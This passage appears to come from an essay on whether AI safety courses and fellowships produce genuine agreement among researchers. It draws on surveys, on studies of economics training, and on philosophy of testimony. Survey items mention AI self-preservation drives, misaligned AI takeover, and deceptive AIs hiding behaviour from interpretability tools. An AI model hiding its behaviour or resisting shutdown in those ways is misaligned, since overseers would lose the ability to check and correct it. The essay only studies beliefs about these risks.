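| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little raised their estimates. Their average rise of 12 points is about what you would get if each of the nine had moved up one range, so most of them didn't go from scepticism to near-certainty. Their confidence in their answers also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

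The four groups began with similar estimates, but by the end, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher ones. An hour of the same talk had therefore moved newcomers' and experts' estimates further apart, which is not what you would expect on the shared-judgment reading. Kestin and Soares give no figure for how the overall spread of answers changed.

Ten experts are too few to conclude much from. Two of them moved down, but if two people each change their minds in a random direction, both will move down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could get more out of the objections raised in the conversation. The experts had probably heard Soares's case many times, so the objections may have been the only part that was new to them.

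### Why the Harvard figures are hard to interpret

People who choose to attend a talk with that title are unusual. Their mean estimate before the event was already 50.5%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Some of that gap comes from the wording, since the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This self-selection would be a serious weakness for most purposes, but it matters less here because introductory courses attract worried people too.

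Social pressure is harder to dismiss. The answers were anonymous, but the audience had just spent an hour with Soares and knew the organisers would compare their two sets of answers. Some may have raised their number to be polite.

The table also has a problem that Kestin and Soares do not discuss. They asked people only after the event how much they had heard before it. Someone struck by several new arguments might well decide that they had known only "a little", while someone unmoved might feel they had heard it all before. This could produce part of the gradient even if prior knowledge made no difference.

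The study had no control group. This matters less for an hour-long talk than for an eight-week course, during which participants also read the news, because little besides the talk could have changed the audience's views in that hour. A comparison group would still have been useful, especially one that heard an equally skilled speaker argue that the danger is small. If newcomers in that group had moved 12 points down, the Harvard result would mostly show that newcomers move toward the view of whoever is speaking.

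Soares also had a stake in the result. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. His co-author on the study, Kestin, ran the conversation. They published the exact wording, the breakdown by familiarity and a long list of limitations, which makes the work easy to check. But readers can't know whether they would have published the study if the talk had changed nobody's mind.

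Kestin and Soares argue that people really were updating their beliefs, because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. Both good evidence and a persuasive speaker can have this effect. Researchers could try to separate the two by including, among the arguments presented, one that specialists on all sides agree is unsound. If newcomers found it as convincing as the others, their new estimates would be poor evidence about AI, however sincerely they held them.

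### Does the change last?

Nobody followed up the Harvard audience. Other brief interventions have also had large immediate effects. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. Because such brief exposure can produce this reaction, immediate reactions are a poor guide to what people will believe a year later.

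The only longer-term follow-up is of conversations. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and discussed their replies. Gates emailed 86 of them five or six months later, and 82 replied. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. The effect may have been stronger among people new to the subject, as at Harvard, but Gates thought this was hard to tell.

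These figures are surprisingly high for one conversation. But Gates had no control group, and participants judged for themselves whether the interview had affected them. The question also didn't specify the direction of the effect, so a researcher who came away with a better reason to reject the arguments could truthfully have answered yes.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a better design for isolating the effect of a text, randomly assigning each of 111 AI experts one of four short readings. Three were warnings about powerful technology, and the fourth, a magazine article on preventing malicious use of AI, served as a baseline. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. With about 28 people for each reading, the survey could reliably detect only quite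 a large difference between readings. A course with thousands of participants could run the same experiment on its reading list and detect much smaller differences.

### What the courses have measured

No AI safety course seems to have published data on its participants' beliefs before and after the course. BlueDot has published career outcomes and reviews its courses in some detail, but it uses other measures. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives figures for attendance, ratings of the readings, and projects. Half the participants submitted a project, and the judges considered 56% of those to be of high quality.

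Jones also gives the BlueDot team's impressions of what participants took away, based on interviews, exercises and facilitators' reports. The team thought participants picked up knowledge "very well", and most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. BlueDot thought it was doing only an okay job on motivation. It thought participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety it thought they should be motivated to work on. It had tried to correct this by shaping their projects, and planned to make the point clearer in the second session of the next course.

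If those impressions are right, the course taught vocabulary better than it taught priorities, even though BlueDot was trying to teach both. This mildly supports the shared-vocabulary reading. It also suggests that at least one organiser has regarded some disagreement about priorities as a fault in the course. The word "misunderstood" could describe someone who didn't follow the case for working on catastrophic risks or someone who followed it and disagreed.

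Some participants do change their minds. One wrote on their blog that their estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen from 10% to 50% after three sessions of BlueDot's course. They were struck by an exercise on how the world would respond to the sudden release of a human-level AI, in which escalation seemed inevitable. This participant had already left a job in the hope of working on AI safety, so their views reflected both selection and teaching. Because they were already worried about AI, a survey question about whether they were worried would not have detected the change.

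Some relevant data are not public. The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of research hackathons, said in a forum comment that they had surveyed attitudes to AI safety before and after their first two events. They offered to share the results privately.

Surveys of this kind are not especially hard to publish. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a university course whose teachers surveyed students in weeks 1 and 13 of its first run. They asked about confidence in using AI for research, not about beliefs, and they state that the answers are not causal evidence because there was no control group. An AI safety course could do at least this much by adding two questions to a form it already collects.

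Comparing people who have taken a course with people who haven't doesn't show whether the course changed their beliefs. In Hirabayashi and colleagues' *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that the world should take extinction risk seriously. The class may have persuaded them, or students inclined to agree may have been more likely to take it.

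### Two weeks of economics for judges

Evidence on whether AI safety courses change beliefs is lacking, so the best guide is research on other training. The most impressive study, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026), examined whether a two-week economics course changed how American federal judges ruled. The legal scholar Henry Manne's centre ran the course from 1976 to 1998, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. The centre paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and by 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

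Judges who never attended the course were different from those who did, so the economists left them out of the main comparison. They looked at how each judge's rulings changed after the course, relative to those of colleagues on the same court in the same year who attended at some other time. The course admitted judges in order of application and for about a decade had more applicants than places, so the year a judge got in was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so the judges who attended weren't getting different cases.

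After the course, appeals court judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental regulators, which economists of Manne's school often criticised. Trial court judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The rise was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but for drug crimes it was smaller and could have been chance. Milton Friedman, one of the lecturers, liked to begin with the case for legalising recreational drugs.

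Ash and colleagues could track these effects reliably for only about six years, because the judges they used for comparison had also attended the course or soon would. When they included all years, the extra economics language disappeared but the shift in votes against agencies remained. This seems to be the opposite of what the shared-vocabulary reading predicts, since the change in judgments outlasted the change in vocabulary. But the difference in language may have disappeared only because other judges were learning the same vocabulary elsewhere.

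There are two other reasons for caution. First, in some versions of the analysis, judges were already moving towards voting against the agencies in the three years before they attended, perhaps because those who were changing their minds anyway signed up. The trend disappears when Ash and colleagues make fairly small changes to the method, but they admit they cannot rule this explanation out. Second, in a study of trial judges' opinions, Cao found that judges' law school education predicted their use of economic language, but training after appointment did not.

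Manne's course included liberal economists as well as conservative ones. One of the liberals, Paul Samuelson, mostly lectured on whatever he liked, usually personal investment. A regular instructor recalled that the liberals were given topics far from their own work, and observed that a liberal teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous. A list of visiting speakers could likewise make an AI safety course look more balanced than it is, because a critic who is asked to explain how neural networks learn doesn't add much disagreement.

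### A semester of economics for students

People have long suspected that studying economics makes students selfish and right-wing, because textbook models assume that everyone pursues their own interest. Girardi and three other economists tested this at the University of Massachusetts Amherst by surveying 207 students at the beginning and end of a semester (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Most were in one of four intermediate microeconomics classes, and the rest were a control group studying nutrition. The students played games for real money that measured generosity and reciprocity, guessed how others would play, and answered questions about policy.

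The method is called difference-in-differences. If E is the economics students' average answer and N is the nutrition students', the estimated effect of the course is:

(E at the end − E at the start) − (N at the end − N at the start)

The first bracket alone would include the effects of anything else that changed over the semester, such as the news or approaching exams. Subtracting the second removes whatever affected both groups equally. It also removes differences that existed on the first day, so the estimate avoids the kind of selection effect that Piotr would cause in a discussion group.

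On the first day, the economics students had a much more favourable view of markets than the nutrition students, and were slightly further to the right and slightly less generous. Over the semester, the two groups changed by about the same amount, except possibly on immigration, where the economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive policy. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) put this shift at 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13, in an earlier analysis of 202 students. After the shift, the economics students still tended to disagree with the policy.

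If the study's other estimates were about as precise as the one for immigration, it could easily have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, used the same kind of comparison with more than 900 students on a bachelor's programme and found that they became less prosocial than similar students elsewhere. Younger students changed more. A whole degree may therefore change students' values even if a single course doesn't.

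Using real money addresses a problem that also affects the Harvard talk. Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) points out that an economics class might make people more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing how they behave. Similarly, an AI safety course might make people more willing to say "60%" aloud. A better test would be whether they choose different projects or give real research money to a different cause.

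### Why the judges changed and the students did not

Sample size probably explains part of the difference. Ash and colleagues had about 200,000 appeals cases and a million criminal sentences, so they could detect changes too small to find among Girardi's 207 students. But the effect on votes against agencies was about half a standard deviation, which Girardi's team should have been able to detect.

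The courses also affected different kinds of belief. People develop generosity from childhood, whereas judges often face a close call when deciding whether a regulator has overreached in a particular case, and they had just learned a method for making that decision. They then used the method at work for years, while students could forget what they had learned after the exam. The law and economics centre also kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, so the two-week course may not be the only cause of the lasting effect.

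The course may also have changed the students' views less because they already liked markets. Students in an intermediate class have normally taken an introductory one, so some of what Girardi's team counted as selection could be the effect of earlier teaching. Similarly, some applicants to MATS may have learned their ranking of risks from BlueDot.

Like the economics students, people who take AI safety courses arrive with the general attitude that the course might otherwise have taught them. This suggests that a course will do little to convince people that AI is dangerous. But like the judges' training, the courses give adults a method for deciding which problems matter, and many graduates go on to read forums and join fellowships where they use it every week. The courses are therefore most likely to have a lasting effect on views about narrower questions that the Harvard survey didn't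 cover, such as which threat model deserves priority.

BlueDot could test this by randomly assigning accepted applicants to one of two consecutive rounds of *AGI Strategy*, which it runs repeatedly. This would deliberately create the kind of chance variation that made the judges' study possible. Both groups would rank a list of threat models and give probabilities when they applied, and again when the first group finished. The second group would not have started yet, so any difference in how the two groups had changed would be due to the course. The comparison would end once the second group started. To learn whether the change lasts six months, BlueDot would have to make some applicants wait that long, or compare its graduates with applicants it had rejected by lottery.

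## How far safety researchers agree with one another

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so the next best test of the two readings is what people already working on AI safety believe. The most useful recent survey covers 59 people who were about to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026 they estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, but estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Any training these leaders share hasn't brought them to the same conclusion on this question. Many of them probably entered the field before today's courses existed, though, so newer researchers could agree more.

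The leaders' priorities were closer together. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. As a group, they leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeover by a misaligned AI, the threat at the centre of Ngo's course. Those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more work on misaligned AI takeover, and the others less.

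A critic in the comments thought the organisers had partly produced this agreement by inviting people with similar views and recommending memos by prominent members of the community that argued for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' votes had pushed those memos up the list. That makes it less likely that the memos shaped the answers, but no less likely that the choice of invitees did. Another attendee thought that about two and a half of the field's five main schools of thought had decent representation.

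The leaders also agreed fairly closely about when AGI would arrive. Half of them gave a date between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which it had a 50% chance of arriving. In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the estimates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. This difference is weaker evidence for the shared-judgment reading than it looks, because AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. The 2026 question also required AI to be able to do only 90% of jobs, rather than all of them, and one commenter thought this had removed much of the uncertainty.

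### Choosing from a longer list

A larger and more varied group agreed less about priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk to choose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, and full agreement would have given three risks 100% each. Centralisation of power, the concern of Luis, the former labour lawyer, came second with 23.5%.

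Only 3% of AI researchers in general named human extinction when describing their greatest worry in their own words, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But people can think a risk deserves attention without it being their greatest worry. In a July 2023 poll cited in Kestin and Soares's Harvard study, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A safety researcher's agreement with such a general statement is therefore weak evidence that a course influenced them.

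### The same words with different meanings

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and a wider online community in 2026. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports 1,444 community votes on 15 statements, about 96 each. The researchers disagreed most about whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) would be more valuable than extra work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, their answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, almost exactly what choosing among the 11 points at random would give.

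CaML's panel included several people who work on animal welfare or s-risks, so its results may have exaggerated that disagreement. On a more technical question, the wider community was more united than the researchers. Of the community's voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The researchers averaged only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Anyone who took the forum vote as expert opinion would have overestimated how sure the experts were.

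Some of the disagreement came from the wording. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* included the statement that animal suffering will not persist after AGI. One commenter took this to mean no suffering at all, and so no animals, but CaML meant a very large reduction. Another commenter said their answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. This is a problem for the shared-vocabulary interpretation, because people who use the same words may not mean the same things by them. However, introductory courses spend much more time on terms such as "inner alignment" than on "suffering", so CaML's polls are a poor test of the vocabulary those courses teach.

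### Knowing the concepts and fearing the risk

In the 2025 survey, Field gave 111 AI experts short readings and also asked how well they knew several AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, Bostrom's term for the way very different goals give an AI the same reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. For instance, an AI built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power.

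Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The experts who knew AI safety concepts least were also the least concerned. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (the correlation was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other). The difference was clearer for scalable oversight. Of those who knew that concept well, 15% thought that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

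Field describes two worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. The beliefs within each tend to go together, but these correlations don't show that the experts form two separate camps. The same correlations could appear if experts were spread evenly from unworried to very worried.

One explanation is that knowing about the research makes people more concerned. Field favours this explanation and suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. The other explanation is that concerned people seek out the knowledge. Similarly, people who know astrological terms are presumably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but teaching astronomers the terms wouldn't make them believe in it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from the ERA fellowship, which Field was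 also attending. They had probably been worried about AI before they applied, and had probably learned the terms by the time they answered. Both explanations could be true if worried people read about the subject and become more worried.

The rest of the survey gives little support to Field's explanation. Respondents' concern rose slightly after the readings, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. The readings were short, though, and people might need longer to absorb an unfamiliar argument.

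Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, averaging 3.71 and 3.35 on a five-point scale. We would expect a larger gap if learning about instrumental convergence made people worry. The two groups differed much more on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 and 3.27. About half of all the experts accepted the claim about self-preservation, so many of them believed something close to instrumental convergence without knowing the term. However, the statement said that these drives would emerge "spontaneously", which may have put off some people who accept the usual argument.

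The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they almost certainly come from seven people. At least five of the seven must have strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. That is close to unanimous, but it shows only that a few people, most of them from one fellowship, agreed.

### What earlier surveys found

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on what they believed and what they thought their community believed. The researchers accurately predicted that their colleagues would be keenest on evaluations and interpretability and least keen on theory. They were less accurate about their colleagues' beliefs. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues generally did. If Wen, who puts loss of control first because the facilitator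 does, had tried to defer to the community on when to expect AGI, Wen would have adopted a view that most of the community did not hold.

Interviews can pick up views that a questionnaire leaves out. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on 17 conversations with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked open questions and told people to answer from their own understanding as far as possible. The most common account of catastrophe was the standard story of takeover by a misaligned AI. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have taken a side, since not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected.

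Alex Turner of Google DeepMind argued that language models are good at working out what people mean, and that if an AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose, another of the experts, gave AI takeover a probability of about 1%. She was more worried about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at around 5%. She argued that most people can now earn something from their labour, which limits how poor they can become, and that AI could remove that limit. Her argument is very close to Luis's question about bargaining power, so at least one person in the field had considered it.

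The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which probably made the field look more divided than it is. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the interviews left out one influential school of thought. Four of the 17 interviewees thought that people in AI safety don't think for themselves enough. One of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many were deferring without realising it, which interviews about people's own views would not reveal.

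Of the 135 prominent AI safety and governance researchers sent a survey in August 2020, 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, they divided 100% probability among six possible explanations. One was a single hostile superintelligence, two came from Christiano's "What failure looks like", and the others were war, misuse and "other scenarios". The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual researchers disagreed a lot. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher, and 64% of researchers gave three or more scenarios no more than 10% each.

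The researchers' estimates differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If the researchers had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, the average difference would have been about 28 points. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the scenarios that people described under it had no public write-up. Many researchers therefore seem to have suspected that the standard list was incomplete, even if they would have disagreed about what was missing.

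Of the 2020 respondents, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is evidence against the claim that early reading fixes people's views permanently. But because most moved in the same direction, they may have been responding to the same new arguments or giving more weight to other scenarios.

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked researchers how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, and the median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively. On a chart of their answers, only four points represented more than one person. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI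 survey results* suggested that the estimates might be higher than earlier ones because of chance, because people who answer publicly give lower estimates, or because respondents knew that Bensinger had sent the survey.

The following year, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions on "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky's list of more than 40 reasons to expect disaster. According to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, they mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They mostly rejected the need for a "pivotal act", a single powerful action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. They were divided over whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. They also listed questions that might explain their disagreements, such as whether AI's abilities would increase smoothly.

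Members of the team often accepted a claim but not the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it. For example, one person mostly agreed that some problems would first appear only when a system was already dangerous, but called this "misleadingly true" because researchers could create similar problems safely beforehand. A survey that recorded only whether people agreed would not have shown this reservation.

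Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disagrees with most of the field on an even more basic question. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said there is no particularly compelling argument that AI will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He works on preventing that outcome because he thinks it is plausible enough to justify a lot of effort. A funder who looked only at what Shah works on could easily mistake him for someone who thinks disaster is the default.

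| Survey | People | Which questions matter | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | 73% wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI | Chance of catastrophe from 5% to 95%; closer agreement on dates |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 | No risk was a top concern for more than 26.8% | The question about top concerns did not ask for probabilities |
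| CaML's panel | 14 | CaML chose the statements | As scattered as random answers on s-risks |
| Field's safety researchers | Probably 7 | Nearly all thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | Nearly unanimous about the off switch |
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 | Knew which research their colleagues favoured | Most did not expect AGI within five years |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 17 | Takeover was the most common story; inequality and loss of trust also came up | Seven accepted the takeover story; two rejected it |
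| Risk scenarios, 2020 | 75 | "Other scenarios" had the highest median | Wide disagreement about every scenario |
| Bensinger's survey | 44 | Bensinger chose both questions | Very few identical pairs of answers |
| DeepMind's alignment team | 8 | Yudkowsky's list set the questions | Agreement on some arguments, division on others |

Researchers agree more about which questions deserve work than about how likely disaster is. This fits the shared-vocabulary reading fairly well, but a common framing would also produce agreement about questions. Most of the surveys can't measure a common framing, because respondents answer questions that someone else chose. If Luis had filled in Bensinger's survey, he could have given an unusual probability, but he couldn't have said that he would have asked about something else.

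### Who counts as a safety researcher

The agreement a survey finds also depends on whom it includes, and the field has no settled definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions. The Safety Conception covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes caused by future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field by its method, as a branch of safety engineering, in which people identify hazards and estimate how likely each one is.

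Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but that people in the field often work as if a narrower definition were correct. One of their examples is Ngo's introduction to AGI safety, which begins with autonomous systems that are more intelligent than people and have goals that conflict with human goals. It was required reading in the first week of Ngo's course, so participants met the narrower definition before they had any reason to question it. A survey that uses that definition to choose respondents will find that safety researchers worry about catastrophe.

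Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the Safety Conception because it would judge all work on AI harms on its merits and give researchers on social harms a place in policy discussions. Someone who thinks catastrophes matter far more than other harms might still want a separate field for catastrophes. The broader definition would include work on private concentration of power, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the field often treats as marginal. Judging by the 2026 summit, the field's leaders seem to be moving toward this definition. Luis might still not fit entirely within the field, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini think questions about whether power is legitimate don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm.

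### The comparison nobody has made

None of these surveys compares respondents' beliefs by the course they took or the mentor they had, and nobody else appears to have published such a comparison. Field compared respondents by career, Bensinger recorded whether they worked on technical research or strategy, and the summit's organisers grouped them by when they expected AGI.

Fellowship organisers know who trained whom, but their published follow-ups, such as MATS's 2025 alumni survey, focus on careers and output. When MATS followed up the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, it found that 75% had published their results in some form. Berg and colleagues have released anonymised data in which some respondents gave MATS as their organisation. This could mean that they worked there, trained there or both, so the data do not reliably show who trained there.

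A proper comparison would need each person's training history, including the year of each course, because the reading lists change quickly. Respondents should first answer an open question about how AI could go badly wrong, before they see a list that might suggest answers. They could then rank threat models, give probabilities and explain a few common terms in their own words.

The survey would also need to include people who know the subject equally well but came to it another way, as Geoffrey Irving did. Ideally, it would also have everyone's answers from before the training. Without those, researchers could at least compare people who took a course with people who were offered a place but couldn't attend.

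The survey would have to be fairly large. A common rule is that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d between two group averages requires about 16s²/d² people in each group, where s is the standard deviation of the answers. The summit attendees' estimates of catastrophe had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. To detect a 10-point difference between graduates of two courses, the survey would need about 90 people from each. A 5-point difference would require about 370 from each, which would be hard to recruit from a field that had about 1,100 people in 2025.

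Comparing mentors is harder. The simplest approach is to check whether two fellows with the same mentor give closer answers than two fellows from the same cohort with different mentors. But MATS now has almost as many mentors as fellows, so one cohort contains few pairs with the same mentor. Older cohorts would be more useful because each mentor had more fellows on average. Privacy is also a problem, because a mentor's name and a year can be enough to identify a fellow, who may still need a reference from that mentor. An outside researcher could hold the names and publish only results for groups of mentors, but fellows would have to trust that researcher before admitting they thought their mentor was wrong.

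## How much agreement among similarly trained people is worth

Until someone makes that comparison, people who rely on agreement among researchers have to decide how much to trust it without knowing how much of it comes from the researchers' shared training. For example, a funder might hear from ten applicants who all took the same course and all rank loss of control as the top priority.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

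In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman examines whether a layperson should side with the larger group when specialists disagree. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing by asking them.

Goldman gives a condition for when a second opinion adds evidence. Suppose one graduate, Wen, believes a claim. Another graduate's agreement gives the funder extra evidence only if that graduate would be more likely to share Wen's belief if it were true than if it were false.

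This follows from Bayes' rule for updating odds. Let H be the claim, W the fact that Wen believes it, and S the fact that the second graduate does. Then:

new odds on H = old odds × P(W | H) / P(W | not H) × P(S | W and H) / P(S | W and not H)

P(W | H) is the probability that Wen believes the claim if it is true. Goldman's condition is that the last fraction is greater than 1.

Suppose the funder starts at even odds. Wen puts loss of control first because the facilitator does, and the facilitator would have an 80% chance of doing so if the claim were true and a 40% chance if it were false. Wen's application doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Marta, who applies next, was in the same group and also took the facilitator's word for it. She was certain to agree with Wen whether or not the claim was true, so her application adds no evidence and the funder should stay at 67%.

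The funder should also stay at 67% if Marta follows the facilitator on only 70% of questions, as long as she is equally likely to do so whether the facilitator is right or wrong. Her fraction is then 0.7 divided by 0.7, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". So a graduate can disagree with the teacher fairly often, and feel independent, but still add no evidence when they agree.

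Adaeze studied the experiments, so her agreement adds some evidence. Given that Wen believes the claim, Adaeze might agree with a probability of 90% if it is true and 60% if it is false. Her agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 2:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%. If someone as reliable as Wen but unconnected to the course had agreed instead, the odds would have doubled to 4:1, or 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show that partly dependent opinions still have some value.

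Goldman describes two ways to be at least partly independent. One is to rely on different evidence, such as a separate experiment. The other is to listen to someone's reasons, think of objections that person never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Luis did this when he argued with the facilitator about the threats on the course's list. But he would have overlooked the missing question about ownership whether or not it was important. His agreement is therefore useful evidence about the order of the list, but almost no evidence about whether it is complete.

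The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts' opinions as independent until they had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. Such shared influence is likely in AI safety, where so much of the early required reading came from a few people.

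Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, since established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those authorities consider basic. Fellowships probably work this way to some extent. MATS applicants whose ranking of risks was close to the program's reference ordering were more likely to appear on a mentor's list. A funder who gives weight to ten people sharing a ranking, and extra weight because they are fellows, may be counting some of the same agreement twice.

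Shared interests can also push people towards the same mistake. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Graduates who hope for a career in AI safety have some interest in the danger being serious, and fellows at an AI company have some interest in it being manageable. Such an interest can bias the people who share it in the same direction, even if they are all honest.

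### Learning from a source and checking it

Some philosophers think this approach undervalues people who learn from others. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea. But he argues that the principle behind Goldman's objection is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

Jennifer Lackey, as Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence*, distinguishes two ways of depending on a source. People who are autonomous in their dependence assess how reliable the source is, watch for reasons to doubt it, and compare what they learn with what they already believe, while non-autonomous people just repeat what the source says. Lackey considers autonomous dependence the minimum for forming beliefs rationally, so it should be common.

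Barnett gives the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checks the answer before copying it, his agreement adds support, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he doesn't check the answer but has satisfied himself that Beth is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. His agreement is worthless only if he copies blindly. Lackey thinks the irrationality of Chad's blind copying is enough to explain why it is worthless, without any special rule about dependent opinions.

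This is a good defense of the courses, because many participants do check what they are taught. One was the data scientist in Finland whose complaint led Ngo to reword his course. If someone like her accepts another of the course's claims, her agreement is stronger evidence than Wen's.

The value of a graduate checking a facilitator's answers depends on how many mistakes the graduate catches. Suppose the facilitator answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If the graduate copies every answer, a funder who hears both can still be only 80% confident in each one. If the graduate catches half of the facilitator's mistakes, as Chad does in one of Barnett's examples, and never changes a correct answer, the two will agree on 90 questions and be right on 80 of them, or 89%. If the graduate works independently and is also right 80% of the time, they will agree on about 68 questions and be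 right on 64 of them, or 94%.

Barnett agrees with Lackey about most versions of the exam, but still thinks a rule about dependence is needed. He imagines millions of people who work out a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person, Dawn, who uses its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, an onlooker should give each answer a 50% chance. The millions are rational and may never have met, but their opinions count as one opinion because they all use the same method.

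In Barnett's view, the value of a second opinion depends on whether someone could have predicted it from the first. If they could have predicted it with certainty, it adds nothing. Suppose a course teaches people to rank threats by how hard the damage would be to reverse, and two participants, one in Lagos and one in Lima, apply this method carefully and both put loss of control first. They meet Lackey's standard, but if the method leaves out something important, both rankings will leave it out. Ranking threats takes much more judgment than looking at a chicken's walk, so their two opinions are worth more than one. But people can catch only the mistakes they know how to recognise, and these two may have learned how from the same course.

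Barnett also points out that Chad's checking adds nothing if he always checks a copied answer but is known never to change one. A funder could therefore ask applicants which of the course's claims they rejected, and why. An applicant who answers well would also have been more likely to reject the claim about loss of control if it had seemed wrong.

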